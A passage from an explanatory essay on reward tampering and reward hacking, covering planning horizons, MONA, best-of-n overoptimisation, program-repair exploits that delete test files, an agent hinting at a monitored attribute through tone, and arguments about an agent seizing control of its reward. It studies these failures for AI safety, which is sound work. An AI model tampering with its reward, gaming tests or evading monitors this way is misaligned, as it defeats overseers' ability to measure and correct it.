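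A robot that is already earning 0.6 per step has no set-up left to do, so g is 0. If tampering is still eight steps away, the robot now needs a horizon of at least 21 to switch. With a horizon of only 10, it will switch if tampering is three steps away or fewer. Distances are measured from the robot's current position, and its work may take it close to the camera, just as exploration took the agent in the maze close to the tile.

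A longer horizon can also favour the task if tampering has consequences. In the earlier example of quick tampering and a slow task, suppose that an engineer notices the tampering after seven rewarded steps and switches the robot off. Tampering immediately is then worth at most 7. A planner with a horizon of 10 looks far enough ahead to count all seven rewards, so it tampers. A planner with a horizon of 19 can get 7.6 by setting up the task, collecting 0.6 for one step and only then tampering, so it starts on the task. At the next step its horizon has moved forward by one, and working now and tampering later is again the better plan. As long as the horizon keeps moving and the tampering opportunity stays three steps away, this planner always plans to tamper later and never does. If the episode has a fixed end that the planner can see, it will tamper shortly before that end.

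### Errors that build up over a long plan

These sums assume that the world model predicts every step correctly. If it is right 95% of the time at each step, and errors are independent and never cancel out, it has a 36% chance of being right about all of the first 20 steps (0.95^20), compared with 86% for the first three. In practice, an early error also tends to make later ones more likely, because the model bases each new prediction on its earlier ones, which may describe situations that were not in its training data.

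A careful planner could allow for this by multiplying the reward at step t by 0.95^t, the chance that its predictions still hold. With slow tampering and the quick task, it then prefers tampering at horizons of 20 or more, instead of 16 or more. At 90% accuracy per step, it doesn't prefer tampering at any horizon. In general, it prefers tampering at some horizon only if q^(k − g) is greater than r, where q is the accuracy per step, which here requires q to exceed about 90.3%. When tampering is the quicker plan, the discount lowers the value of the task more than the value of tampering.

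This assumes that both plans are equally hard to predict, which may understate how hard the task is to plan. Once a rag covers the lens, the image stays black and the score stays the same until somebody removes the rag, so the model has little left to get wrong. To predict the score from sorting, the model has to keep predicting where each part lands.

Many planners make no such allowance and act as if their model were correct. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied such planners, with models learned from limited data, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They controlled the horizon through a discount factor γ, which multiplies the weight of reward by γ for each further step into the future and gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. They found that a planner can earn more over the long run by planning with a shorter horizon than the one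 its designers use to judge it.

Their explanation is overfitting. A planner that considers only immediate reward has one possible best policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation), barring ties. As the horizon lengthens, more policies could be best, depending on how the model predicts the world will respond. In a world with ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be best if the horizon is long enough. Having more candidates raises the chance that one of them looks good only because the model is wrong. A planner with a long horizon and a poor model may therefore find exploits that exist only in its model, and gain nothing when it tries them.

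Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random worlds of that size, with a true γ of 0.99. They built models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best planning horizon was well below the true one at every amount of data, and it grew as the data increased.

They found much the same with Monte Carlo tree search on RockSample, a standard test problem, where the planner had an accurate model and its errors came from sampling too few futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and that depth increased with the number of samples. A designer who tunes the horizon for reward will therefore tend to lengthen it as the model and the search improve, unintentionally allowing the planner to find slower kinds of tampering.

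A planner can look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how quickly model errors build up around each situation and sets a shorter horizon where they build up faster. The method learned more efficiently than the alternatives it was compared with. A sorting robot that planned this way would probably look far ahead around the trays, where it has practised thousands of times, and only a few steps ahead around the camera, which it has never touched. That would make tampering harder to find as long as the robot left the camera alone.

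When the planner's model is accurate, a short horizon mostly saves compute, and it may reduce the reward the planner earns. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari trace the size of that loss to features of the problem, some of which concern only the rewards and others only how actions change the situation. The loss differed between two problems in AIXIjs. Planning two steps ahead often did well enough in the maze, but planning five steps ahead in the chain missed nearly all the available reward.

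### Shortening the horizon on purpose

If slow tampering needs a long horizon, designers could keep the horizon short as a safety measure, but the agent may then fail at any task that takes planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximise the immediate reward plus all the reward expected later. MONA replaces the expected later reward with an *approval* score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

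The overseer has to give this score without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is good. If a step helps only as preparation for tampering that the overseer hasn't thought of, it earns no extra approval.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox. In most experiments, the grid is four squares by four, with a hole in one corner and two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera points along the row towards the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can first block the camera's view with a box, so that the episode continues, and then push both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera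 is a form of tampering because the camera determines when the reward stops, even though it doesn't measure the reward.

A second box is worth as much as 100 steps of delay, and no episode is that long. Any planner whose horizon covers the whole tampering plan should therefore prefer it. But the plan takes more steps than pushing in one box, so a short horizon might prevent tampering while still letting the planner do the task.

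The agent calculated the best behaviour exactly for a given horizon M, which the experiment varied from 1 to 50. The approval score came from a policy that pushes in one box and stops. With M = 1, which is MONA itself, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. Longer horizons made tampering more common but also tended to improve performance, particularly when random noise made the approval less accurate. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the task well without tampering for at least one horizon.

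Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though it tampered less than it did with very noisy approval. In another version, the boxes were partly see-through, and blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes were needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent tampered. This matches the horizon example, where a larger k raises the horizon at which tampering beats doing the task.

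MONA changes what the agent prefers more than what it finds. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. After training with MONA, it stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box. The network could already tamper, but training no longer rewarded the first step of tampering.

The MONA paper reports two further experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a model that would write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The tests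 are part of the reward channel here, so weakening them is tampering. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate tests that it hadn't written.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4 by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4.

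MONA gives up some reward that nobody wanted the agent to have, like the extra score in the loan experiment, but it also gives up good plans that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each point onwards, so it isn't limited to imitation. Even so, they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would rather improve monitoring.

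### Tampering that fits inside a short horizon

A short horizon does not prevent tampering that earns reward within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could skip the weak tests and write code that looks up the expected answers, and MONA would not discourage that. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an even simpler case. It gives its reward in the same step, so a planner with a horizon of 1 would use it if its model included the box.

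The designer partly decides what counts as one step. It might be one arm movement, one web request or one whole turn of a conversation. If the robot has a ready-made routine for draping a rag, five commands become one, and a planner with a horizon of 1 can now consider draping the rag. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps so small that an agent can't do unacceptable damage in any one of them. They admit that this may severely restrict very capable agents, and nobody knows how small the steps would need to be.

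Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval score for its current action, which is part of the reward channel. If the overseer is a person, a persuasive but misleading explanation could be enough to interfere with that score.

The protection also fails if the approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, each summary's approval score came from giving the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the hints influenced the copy's decisions. The training horizon was still one step, but the approval score now included the outcome of the next step.

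Finally, an agent can get close to a tampering opportunity by accident. If the early steps of a long tampering plan also help with the task, the agent will take them for that reason, and the remaining steps may then fit inside its planning horizon. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of exploits. They think agents are very unlikely to stumble on long exploits this way in the real world, where plans that look good but do harm are hard to find without searching for them. Such accidents are much more likely if the means of tampering are close to where the agent works, as the camera is for the sorting robot.

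## How many plans the planner tries

Two robots with the same world model and the same horizon can still choose different plans if one tries ten plans before it acts and the other tries five thousand. Suppose each robot draws complete plans at random from a guide that favours sorting, predicts each plan's reward, and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. Sorting plans get predicted rewards of up to 0.95, because the gripper usually drops something. One plan in a thousand drapes the rag over the lens, and its predicted reward is 1.

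The robot will use the rag if that plan comes up even once. A plan that has probability p of coming up on each draw has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of coming up at least once in n draws. With p = 0.001, that is 1% for ten draws, about 50% for 700 and 99.3% for 5,000. Both robots would prefer the rag to sorting if they compared the two, but the robot that tries ten plans hardly ever makes the comparison. A planner that tries only a few plans will usually return a common one, and trying more makes it more likely to return the highest-scoring plan, even if that plan is rare.

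In the earlier random sampling example, the planner stopped at the first plan that earned any reward, so a large number of honest solutions made tampering unlikely. Here the planner keeps drawing plans after it has found a good sorting plan. Once n is large enough, the number of good sorting plans makes no difference.

### Common exploits, ties and weak exploits

The calculation assumes that the exploit is rare and outscores every other plan. The table gives the chance that the planner picks an exploit under this assumption and three others.

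| Case | 1 plan | 10 plans | 500 plans | 5,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit is 0.1% of plans and outscores the rest | 0.1% | 1% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Exploit is 30% of plans and outscores the rest | 30% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Exploit is 0.1% of plans and ties for first place with honest plans that make up 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1% | 1% |
| Exploit is 30% of plans and scores second to honest plans that make up 1% | 30% | 88% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

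If exploits are common, limiting the planner to a few plans gives little protection. If an exploit only ties with honest plans, and the planner breaks ties at random, it picks the exploit about one time in a hundred however many plans it tries. If the best honest plans score higher than the exploit, trying more plans first makes the planner more likely to pick the exploit, then nearly rules that out because the planner eventually finds those honest plans.

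Making the parts easier to sort usually won't produce a tie between sorting and covering the lens, even though the robot's reward can't exceed 1. The predicted reward for sorting has to allow for the occasional dropped part, so it falls slightly short of 1, whereas a covered lens sends the same black image every time. A planner that always picks the plan with the highest prediction will cover the lens with the rag even if the advantage is only 0.001.

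### Best-of-n selection in language models

Researchers have measured the effect of trying more plans most directly in language models. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output. Each answer corresponds to a complete plan. The language model determines how often each kind of answer comes up, and the reward model supplies the predicted reward. The exploits are mostly gaming rather than tampering, because a bad answer with a high score exploits the reward model's mistakes without altering the reward model.

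*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item's value the most, and the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. The paper proves that, as the number of answers n grows, the average true quality of the chosen answer either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. This doesn't show that quality must eventually fall, although the paper presents it as showing that reward hacking is inevitable. Whether quality does fall depends on how the reward model errs among the answers it scores highest.

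One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a scoring rule that matched true quality except among the highest-scoring answers, where it gave better scores to worse answers. Best-of-n samples n answers and picks the one with the highest score. As n grew, the true quality of the chosen answer rose at first and then collapsed, even though the rule was right about nearly all the answers. If the rule is wrong only about the top 5%, the highest-scoring of ten answers falls in that group 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of fifty does so 92% of the time. With that 5% error, a less greedy selection method, which gives lower-scoring answers some chance of being chosen, earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50.

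They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, quality again peaked and then fell as n increased. When a small reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout, picking an answer at random worked best.

More recent measurements use questions with known answers, so they don't need a second reward model to judge quality. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers per question. They suspected that the reward model was reliable only on typical answers, and a wide search is more likely to turn up rare ones. To test this, they trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, and their "caution"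 method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score.

| Test | Peak accuracy, best-of-n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Accuracy at n = 512 with caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

Searching widely removed nearly all of the accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard. Caution recovered much of it, although the small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did even better, reaching 22.1% accuracy at n = 512. That is fairly strong evidence that rare answers caused most of the decline, at least for this language model and reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about unlikely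 outputs, and proposes a variant that behaves like best-of-n up to a chosen limit and gains nothing from further samples. Both remedies have a drawback for a planner, since they can steer it away from unusual plans that are also very good.

### Why more samples sometimes help

The best honest answer also scores higher with more samples, so a wide search harms accuracy only if the best wrong answer's score rises faster. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when that happens. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so as n grows, the standard deviation comes to matter more than the mean.

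If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy rises at first and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at around

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This crossover is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A designer who tests a system with a few hundred samples may therefore see only improvement, even if a much wider search would return mostly exploits.

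Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread, which makes accuracy rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. They then tried a rule that estimates n* from the scores, without knowing which answers are right, and stops sampling there. With the reward model that was easiest to exploit, the rule saved computation and improved accuracy on problems where sampling many answers did harm. On problems where more samples kept helping, it didn't improve accuracy.

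An imperfect scorer slows progress even when enough samples would eventually lead to the right answer. With a perfect checker, the planner fails only if no sample is right, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, n. Yano and colleagues show that with bell-curve scores and an imperfect reward model, the chance of failure shrinks only as a power of n.

### Searching for patches

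Automatic program repair shows what happens when the search has almost no understanding of the task. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. The repair system then does the following:

1. It looks for statements that are likely to contain the fault, for example because the failing test runs them and the other tests don't.
2. It changes the program at one of those places, perhaps by deleting a statement, copying one from elsewhere or altering a condition.
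3. It runs the tests on the patched program.
4. It accepts the patch if the program passes every test, and otherwise tries another.

In automated program repair, the tests serve as the reward channel, and a patch that passes them without fixing the fault is an exploit. A system called GenProg evolves patches by keeping the versions of the program that pass the most tests and changing them further. Its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

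Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked GenProg's 414 reported patches. Only 110 passed all the tests, and only 5 were correct, covering two bugs. Of the 110, 104 only deleted part of the program or made it exit early. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature stopped the failure. One such patch deleted a faulty safety check and reopened a security hole that would let an attacker run code on the machine.

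A narrow search was enough to find these exploits because deletions that satisfy weak tests are common. Qi and colleagues wrote a simple system, Kali, that can only remove functionality. They gave it about 700 to 1,700 candidate patches for each bug where it or an earlier system found a passing patch. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2.

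Most of the programs initially failed only one test, so GenProg's score didn't improve until a patch passed every test. Qi and colleagues note that evolution can turn into random search with a reward that comes only at the end. When they fixed the faulty test scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found none. Blocking the exploits didn't lead GenProg to correct patches, probably because it could reach few of them.

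### A larger space of patches

Later systems could generate more correct patches, but still had to tell them apart from wrong patches that also passed the tests. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two such systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 bugs. For 45 of the bugs, none of the search spaces they tried contained a correct patch. Most of the others had only one correct patch, and none had more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. For the php programming language, which had more than ten times as many tests as any other program in the study, they were only tens of times as common.

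Prophet searches for patches in an order learned from patches written by people. With its standard settings, it found 285 passing patches for 13 php bugs, and only 18 of those patches were correct. Yet for 10 of the 13 bugs, the first passing patch was correct. A well-guided search can therefore find honest solutions first even when exploits greatly outnumber them.

Long and Rinard then enlarged the search space by letting the systems change any of 2,000 statements instead of 200 and make more complicated changes. For programs other than php, this raised the number of bugs with a correct patch somewhere in the space from 6 to 11. But the number for which Prophet found a correct patch first fell from 5 to 2, and for php it fell from 10 to 4. Prophet now failed to fix 9 php bugs, 4 because a wrong patch passed first and 5 because the 12-hour time limit ran out.

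This effect differs somewhat from the one measured in language models. All passing patches have the same score and the system takes the first one it finds, so a wrong patch only has to come before a correct one, not outscore it. Adding more candidates hurt because it weakened the advantage of a good ordering and used up time. Better tests or a better guide would have helped more than a larger search.

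### Tampering by accident

Most bad patches exploit weak tests, which is gaming, but a few cases from program repair involve tampering. One of the programs GenProg had to repair was the php interpreter, which runs php programs. The script that ran the tests was also written in php, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script grading it. If the script crashed, or stopped early and reported no error, GenProg counted the test as a pass. Qi and colleagues found that only 29 of GenProg's php patches really passed all the tests.

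*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who work with simulated evolution, describes a clearer case. In one GenProg experiment, a program scored higher the closer its output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still obviously broken. One of them had deleted the files, so the test had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that program and all the others.

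GenProg evaluated each program by running it, which had all of the program's real effects, including any on the reward channel. It could therefore tamper with its reward without any representation of the test, the files or itself. Tampering required only that the search produce a file-deleting program once and that the test give full marks for a missing file. Every other program then benefited from the deletion too, so the search no longer selected for working ones.

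The same collection includes two cases of GenProg gaming its evaluation. When the tests checked only whether a list was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. When the score penalised processor use, it produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than doing what the experimenter wanted. But they chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such exploits occur but not how often.

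### Newer cases

The sequel to that collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), covers machine learning more widely. In one case, researchers evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored each prompt by estimating how likely the answer was to be unsafe. The search produced text so strange that the scoring model began to rate safe answers as unsafe, and the researchers' archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. They fixed this by having a judge compare answers instead of scoring each one.

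In another case, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The researchers wanted puzzles for every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments that described simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied these descriptions into its labels. The researchers stopped this by removing the comments before labelling. This exploit is close to tampering because it worked by misleading the model that labelled the puzzles.

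Dharna and colleagues also describe a rare exploit that earlier methods had missed. In the computer game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. The scoring program checked whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. The agent learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so that nearby monsters keep changing appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the agent got its reward. Like the rag, the hallucination corrupted the scoring program's input.

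The agent was a learner rather than a planner, but how widely it explored seems to have mattered in much the same way as how many plans a planner tries. An extra reward, based on a language model's judgement of progress, encouraged it to explore. The researchers suspected that this exposed it to rarer parts of the game than earlier agents had reached.

### How far patches stand in for plans

A patch resembles a plan because a search generates it, evaluates it and keeps it if it scores well enough. The repair studies are especially useful because they count both exploits and honest solutions in the same search space, which few other experiments do. But the correct patches in those spaces were all small changes, much like the exploits, so the counts are weak evidence about tasks like sorting, where the honest solution takes many more steps. Nearly all the exploits counted are also gaming rather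 than reward tampering.

The most important difference is that a repair system actually runs each patch, while a bounded planner evaluates each plan with its world model. If GenProg had used a world model that left out the stored files, a program that deleted them would have looked useless, and trying thousands more programs wouldn't have changed that. A planner that tests its plans in a working copy of the real software is closer to a repair system, because the copy may include the reward channel even if the planner doesn't know about it.

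Like a long horizon, a wide search can turn up exploits that exist only in a flawed world model. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then used an evolutionary search to find a way of playing inside the imitation. The search found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs and put out fireballs already forming. This earned a high score in the imitation, but moving that way doesn't stop fireballs in the real game.

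## What the planner must know about its reward and itself

A bounded planner can't recognise a tampering plan if its world model leaves out the reward channel. This is the best reason to think tampering is harder to find than the task. GenProg didn't have this limitation because it ran every candidate program for real.

Suppose the robot's search happens to propose the five commands that drape the rag over the lens. The plan will beat sorting only if the world model makes three predictions:

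- The rag will change the image. The model has to treat the camera as an object that the arm can affect, and not just as a source of pictures of the table.
- The black image will get a score of 1. It could just as well produce an error or a score of 0, so the model needs some knowledge of the scoring program.
- The reward will keep coming. Somebody might remove the rag or switch off the robot, and some kinds of tampering could damage the computer that the agent runs on.

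To sort parts, the planner only needs a model that predicts a higher score when a part lands in its tray. Tampering depends on three predictions all being right. If the planner is 70% sure of each one, given that the earlier ones are right, it is about 34% sure of all three. If failure brings no reward, a tampering plan that would bring 1 per step if it worked has an expected reward of only about 0.34 per step, so an arm that already gets 0.6 per step by sorting would keep sorting.

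Everitt and colleagues' analysis is compatible with this argument. They draw a diagram of what influences what and look for paths that lead from the agent's actions through the reward channel to its reward. The agent has no incentive to tamper in that way if there is no such path, but finding one means only that an incentive is possible. In 2021 they thought that reinforcement learning agents mostly weren't capable of serious tampering. They expected tampering to become more common as agents improved, for instance at planning and at predicting the effects of their actions in unfamiliar surroundings.

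In one of their examples, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. A planner with an exact copy of the game as its world model wouldn't need to know about the bug, but it would have to find the right moves. If the planner had instead learned its model from ordinary play, the model would almost certainly lack the bug, and no amount of search within it could find the exploit.

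### How much knowledge tampering takes

"Knowledge of the reward channel" can mean very different amounts of knowledge:

- *A known trick.* The arm once knocked a rag onto the lens and received a reward of 1 until somebody took the rag away. Its world model now predicts high reward whenever a rag is in that position. The model needn't represent the lens, the image, the scoring program or the agent.
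- *A general suspicion.* The planner believes that there is some way to alter its rewards but doesn't know what it is. This gives it a reason to experiment. It doesn't pick out the rag plan from the other 1,023 sequences of five commands.
- *An untried mechanism.* The planner works out in advance that a rag would black out the image and that the scoring program would give a black image full marks.

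The planner may need to know much about itself only when it hasn't tried a mechanism before, and even then, how much it needs to know depends on the mechanism. To predict what the rag would do, the robot needs a model of the camera and the scoring program, but it can know very little about its own code. Predicting the effect of overwriting its stored reward requires it to know that it is a program on a particular computer, that a certain memory location holds its reward, and that it will keep reading that location afterwards.

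*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent with a good world model can use what it knows about past rewards to work out how to get reward in new situations, including through mechanisms it has never tried. The paper compares the agent to a grizzly bear that plays games for fish and loses interest in the games once it understands where the fish come from. An agent that has already found a way to tamper with its reward by chance, however, can repeat it without understanding the people who provide the reward.

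A planner may have a model of a mechanism it has never used because wide competence requires one. *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent observes its environment fully, which a robot with one camera does not. What the agent must know also depends on which goals are in the set. A robot that only sorts parts doesn't need a model of the camera. If the engineers also ask it to clean lenses, adjust the lighting and fix faults in the scoring program, it will need most of the knowledge required for tampering.

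### Six assumptions about an advanced agent

Cohen and colleagues argued that an agent's history can equally well support the reading that reward follows the task or the reading that it follows what the camera sends. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives six assumptions that lead from this ambiguity to an agent that seizes control of its reward, and says where the third and fourth can fail. The other entries in the right-hand column follow from the limits of a bounded planner.

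| Assumption | Does a bounded planner meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person does. | Often not. Its world model may contain only one account of where reward comes from. |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | Not if it acts on its single best model, because it then sees nothing to gain from a test. |
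| 3. The camera reading isn't far less plausible to it than the task reading. | It depends on the task. A chess program fails. |
| 4. Experiments are cheap. | Not if its horizon is short. |
| 5. With enough kinds of action available, it is possible to gain lasting control of the reward. | This is mostly a fact about the world, but the planner may not find the plan. |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents when winning is possible. | Probably not, since people may well out-plan it. |

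Cohen illustrates the first assumption with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do very well, it has to spend its early attempts at each game guessing what earns points and testing those guesses. Cohen doesn't regard the second assumption as inevitable either, having designed an agent that violates it. But Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

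The chess program fails the third assumption because "I get reward when I win" is a very simple account of its history. The rival account must include a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a way to interfere with that computer. The program would also struggle to test the rival account, because it can only move pieces. Cohen points out that the difference in complexity between the two accounts is smaller for an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of cameras and computers. Such an agent needs little extra modeling to represent the camera reading.

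A small calculation shows how the third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step by sorting, and that testing the camera reading takes five steps during which it earns nothing. If the reading is right, the robot earns 1 per step from then on. If it is wrong, the robot goes back to sorting. With probability p for the camera reading and a horizon of m steps, the test is worthwhile if

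p × 0.4 × (m − 5) > 3, or m > 5 + 7.5/p.

If the two readings are equally plausible, the robot needs a horizon of more than 20 steps. AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the robot does the same and the camera reading takes 7 more bits to describe than the task reading, it needs a horizon of about 970 steps. If the camera reading takes 20 more bits, it needs about 7.9 million. Cohen gives an extreme case in which one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the other (a gap of about 30 bits) and the agent cares only about its next five rewards, so it plainly should not bother to test.

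Designers might try to widen the gap. One interviewer suggested blocking the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the engineers would need some signal, such as a button, to tell the agent this. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sends unless someone presses the button, which is only slightly more complicated than the same rule without the button. Many such measures together might make the camera-based interpretation too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like people to investigate that.

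The interviewers also raised the short-plan view with Cohen, asking whether we should expect an agent to change a line of code before it tries to take over the world, since changing the code sounds much easier. Cohen answered that an agent that only changed the code would run a real risk that people would notice and shut it down, so this would be a poor way to get reward for long. His answer assumes that the agent can foresee the shutdown and cares about the rewards it would lose. A planner would see no drawback if it knew the scoring program well but had no model of the engineers, or if its planning horizon ended before they shut it down.

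So the knowledge argument doesn't always favour the honest solution. A planner that doesn't understand its reward channel may miss tampering plans, but it will also overrate crude ones if it doesn't know how people would respond. Cohen treats crude tampering as unimportant because people can stop it, and doubts that the argument carries over to agents that are only somewhat advanced, so the argument is weak evidence about what a bounded planner would do.

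### Tampering without a model of oneself

AIXI is a test case for how much self-knowledge an agent needs to tamper with its reward, because AIXI has no self-knowledge in the usual sense. It considers only computable hypotheses and isn't computable itself, so none of those hypotheses can contain an exact copy of it. Hutter's cut-down version has a similar problem, since its own program is longer than any program it considers.

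Critics of AIXI conclude that it can't represent itself as part of the world. In their best-known example, AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen. Observations keep arriving under all its hypotheses, so it can compare what it might observe after the anvil lands, but it can't predict that its observations will end.

Defenders reply that AIXI only has to predict how its observations and rewards depend on its actions. It can represent its death as a black image and the lowest reward from then on. Its camera, cables and motors follow computable physics, so AIXI can learn how they work, including how to interfere with the input that carries its reward, without recognising any of this equipment as its own.

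Much of this disagreement is about self-preservation rather than tampering. Some critics accept that AIXI would interfere with its physical input to get more reward, but doubt that it would protect the computer it runs on, since it would see no connection between damage to that computer and its own future choices. A bounded planner could be in the same position. The robot could predict accurately that a rag over the lens brings a reward of 1, while treating the computer in the corner as an ordinary object. It would find the rag plan, prefer it and probably carry it out. But it might wreck the computer by pulling the nearest rag out of its cooling fan, or block the fan while reaching for the lens.

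Self-knowledge may therefore matter more for keeping a reward than for finding a way to tamper with it. Cohen makes the related point that an agent that has already secured nearly all the reward it could get has good reason to leave its own computer alone, because interfering with it could damage the agent's ability to act. The agent can take this precaution only if it knows which computer it runs on.

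### Six places to tamper

How much the agent must know about itself also depends on where in the reward channel it interferes. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts with AIXI, an agent that is outside its world, and moves one part of it at a time into the world, where the agent's actions can affect that part. This gives six possible targets. The table gives examples for the sorting robot.

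| What the agent alters | Example | When it can raise reward |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | Overwrite the stored score with a 1 | Always |
| The reward function | Rewrite the scoring program so that every image scores 1 | Always |
| The observation signal | Replace the image data in the cable with a picture of a tidy table | If reward depends on observations |
| The way the world produces observations | Cover the lens, so that every table gives a black image | If reward depends on observations |
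| The agent's beliefs | Edit the memory that records where the parts are | If reward depends on beliefs |
| The way the agent updates its beliefs | Rewrite the update routine so that any image counts as evidence of a tidy table | If reward depends on beliefs |

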